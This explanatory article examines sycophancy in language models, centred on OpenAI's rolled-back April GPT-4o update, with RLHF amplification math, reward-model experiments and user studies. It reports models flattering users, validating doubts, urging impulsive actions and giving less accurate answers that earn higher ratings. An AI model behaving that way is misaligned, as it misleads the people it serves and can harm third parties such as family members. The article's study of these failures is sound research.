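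A hypothetical example shows how an extra signal can make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the correction. With weights of 0.8 for the primary signal and 0.2 for the thumbs signal, the correction leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

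OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI says such tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A good result was less informative because the update had been trained to earn some of the same kind of feedback. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

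OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) late on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out that week and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

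### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Two years earlier, Sharma, Tong and colleagues had looked for a preference for agreement in ordinary labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), they analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and the researchers used these features to predict which reply the labellers had preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data.

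Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply labellers chose, though not always the strongest. The effect was small, as no single feature changed the probability that labellers would choose a reply by more than about 6%. Truthful replies also had an advantage.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions they were judging, so they may have chosen wrong replies because they couldn't check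 them rather than because they liked agreement. A user who gives a thumbs-up may do so for both reasons.

Agreement can also be the right response, since users are often correct. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They graded answers in Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with labellers from five countries. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

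| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less | Share won by the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Labellers often preferred agreement most strongly where it was appropriate, but the datasets differed where it wasn't. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, labellers in Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, while those in Community Alignment chose it 2.3 points less often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that labellers generally reward flattery. They add that a reward model could still learn a broad link between agreement and reward from data in which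 most of the agreement was deserved.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

A weak preference in the labels can become a strong tendency in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training with a KL penalty ideally multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.) The probability of agreement after training is therefore

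$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[A\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

where "ref" marks averages over the starting policy's answers. Subtracting the starting probability gives the change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[A\,e^{r/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

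The denominator is always positive, so agreement increases exactly when it has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$.

When optimisation is light, $\beta$ is large and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The 1 is a constant and adds nothing to the covariance, and the denominator is close to 1. If $p$ is the share of starting answers that agree, the change is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A, r) = \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

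where $\bar r$ is the average score of each kind of answer. A little optimisation therefore increases agreement if the agreeing answers score higher on average than the others.

Suppose half of the starting policy's answers agree with the user, half correct the user, and 60% of labels favour agreement. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, the Bradley-Terry gap between the two scores is 0.405. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, the same factor as for longer answers that won 60% of comparisons.

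| $\beta$ | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of answers that agree | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98.3% | 151% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, about 98% of answers agree with the user, although 40% of the labels favoured correction. The first-order estimate gives an impossible value at that point, so it's useful only for light optimisation.

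The 60-to-40 split is close to the 59% in two of the datasets above. Even the weak preference in Community Alignment, which gives a gap of about 0.10, would raise agreement from 50% to 73% at $\beta = 0.1$. But these figures assume that the reward model has learned to reward only agreement. A real one also learns to reward accuracy, and agreeable answers may have won for other reasons.

A policy that rarely agrees at the start can still come to agree much more often. If 1% of the starting answers agree, the same reward gap raises their share to 37% at $\beta = 0.1$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when $p$ is near zero, and Shapira and colleagues say that a policy confident in its own knowledge would effectively escape the problem. Their claim holds if the optimisation is light or $p$ is tiny.

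### When scores vary within each kind of answer

In practice, agreeing answers vary in score, and strong optimisation favours the few that score highest. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 2, for an average of 0.2. Starting from an even split, training at $\beta = 1$ lowers agreement to 38%. At $\beta = 0.1$, over 99.9% of answers agree with the user, because the policy now strongly favours the agreeing answers that score 2. A developer who stopped at light optimisation would see sycophancy falling and might wrongly expect more training to help.

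Agreeing answers can also win most labels but score lower on average than correcting ones. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the gap in average scores equals the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning, taken over pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of labels against nine tenths of the corrections, but only 1% against the remaining tenth, which are much better. They win 54% of labels overall, but the average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.405 - 0.1 \times 4.595 = -0.09$, so light optimisation would slightly reduce agreement.

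Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this. It would apply to thumbs data, where the user does both. A fairly cheap test would be to have other people label the same answers.

### What happened in tests with reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so the reward favoured correction on most of them.

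They then had a policy write $N$ answers of its own and selected the one with the highest score. As $N$ grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher and fell on the others, roughly as the formula predicts. The experiment newly showed that a reward gap measured on one model's answers could predict how sycophancy changed in another's. It doesn't show that labellers' preferences caused the gap.

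Results from a complete training process are more mixed. When Sharma and colleagues selected replies with the Claude 2 reward model, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. But two rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, as the model gave more positive feedback on work the user said they liked and more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training probably contributed too.

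### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove that one particular penalty keeps agreement from rising above its starting level while changing the ordinary training result as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agree}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{other}\big]}\right\}$$

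In the 60-to-40 example, the penalty of 0.405 cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 50%, so the policy is still wrong half the time. The penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any that was already there.

They didn't test this penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal from each answer's score when choosing the best of several. To use the penalty, developers would need a way to detect agreement, and a policy trained against a detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Developers would also need to know which beliefs are false, which is feasible for arithmetic but much harder when a user says they were right to stop speaking to their brother.

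Another option is to rely less on human reactions and score answers by written rules. The rules can contain the same bias, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed with a small Llama model. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, versus 36.9% for models trained on the opposite instructions. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this result. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

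### Immediate reactions and considered judgements

A thumbs-up records a user's immediate reaction, which is only one of the things developers could try to improve. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a quarrel with their sister, is told they did nothing wrong, and gives the answer a thumbs-up. A week later, they may wish ChatGPT had asked for her side of the story. Developers could also consider whether the two made up. The best answer can differ depending on whether developers prioritise the immediate reaction, the later judgement or the outcome, so they have to choose between them.

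Social media companies faced this choice earlier, because they rank posts by what people are likely to click on, reply to or linger over. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked whether users of Twitter (now X) wanted what its ranking showed them. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking selected for each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

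Overall, people wanted the tweets chosen by the ranking very slightly more than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations). But they wanted the political tweets it chose less than the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets it chose were also angrier and more hostile towards the other political side. Twitter's own tests had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site, even though it chose political tweets they said they wanted less.

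Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person said they wanted. Anger and hostility decreased, but mostly because there were fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore reduced hostility overall but may have worsened the bias towards agreement, because people seem to want agreement even when they have time to think. But each person had so few tweets that there may not have been many civil ones from the other side to choose from.

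### How people rate sycophantic answers

In some experiments, people liked sycophantic chatbots more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. People rated the endorsing chatbot's responses about 9% higher in quality. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one over a neutral one and one that challenged them. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

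Other experiments suggest that this preference has a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people economic and social decisions to make. Participants found the ordinary version of a chatbot more useful and more enjoyable than one told to be more sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran two studies with about 200 people each. Participants rated a chatbot told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the default, but they didn't rate explicitly sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default.

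These results are compatible because the default models were already fairly sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's default model was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported what the person was inclined to do. They suggest that current models may be close to the level of validation that users like best. If so, training on users' ratings would discourage both extreme flattery and correction. However, the studies used different tasks, and people may want more sympathy about a family conflict than about an investment.

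The effects on people also depend on which chatbots are compared. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves as 25% more in the right than people who talked to the other chatbot, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions by the end than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

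In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who used the default chatbot moved away from their initial leanings compared with a group that had no chatbot, and their answers were somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Extra sycophancy weakened the shift away from initial leanings but didn't make people more extreme than those with no chatbot. So a sycophantic adviser can still be better than none if it also provides useful information. This is a serious point against the more alarming accounts, although it doesn't show that the sycophancy itself helped.

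Users may not notice when one chatbot is more sycophantic than another. If they don't, their ratings can't steer training away from sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solving problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, gave both similarly high ratings for helpfulness and reliability.

### Users' approval and paternalism

There are still good reasons to use thumbs data. A user knows whether a recipe worked or an explanation made sense, while a contractor reading the same answer might not. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also comes from far more people than a few dozen contractors, and it was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it decided to withdraw the April update.

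A critic could accuse a company of paternalism if it overrides what users like. OpenAI has said it will block a release based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good, which lets a few employees overrule the measured reactions of the people who use the product. Adults may reasonably want encouragement after a bad day, and giving it a thumbs-up isn't necessarily a mistake. Choosing a flattering response once doesn't show whether the person wants flattery or is merely swayed by it.

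This objection is strongest when the user has asked for comfort, knows they are getting it and is the only person affected. It is weaker when the user wanted to know whether something was true. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Correcting such a person may lower their rating of the answer, but it serves a preference they have stated. The objection is also weaker when other people are harmed, as the sister is if a chatbot talks someone out of apologising to her.

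Developers can avoid some of the conflict by asking users again later or by letting them choose a style in advance, but neither fully resolves it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the three weeks, so later ratings could favour sycophancy even more.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. It also planned an optional early testing phase, more weight on hands-on testing, and clearer notes on the limitations of each update. In its first account, OpenAI promised to weight feedback heavily towards long-term satisfaction and to give users more control, including a choice of default personalities. OpenAI announced these plans in the week after the failure, and the announcements don't show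 whether it carried them out. Long-term satisfaction is also a proxy for whether the advice was good.

Personalisation may need particular care. OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models from several companies with invented user profiles. Putting a matching profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so some developers have evidently kept sycophancy very low, at least on this test.

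OpenAI's newer models still have the problem to some degree. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer. The model's accuracy was 59.6% by default and 81.9% when it was told to put accuracy first. People rated the more accurate version as less satisfying to talk to, so training on their ratings would favor the less accurate one.
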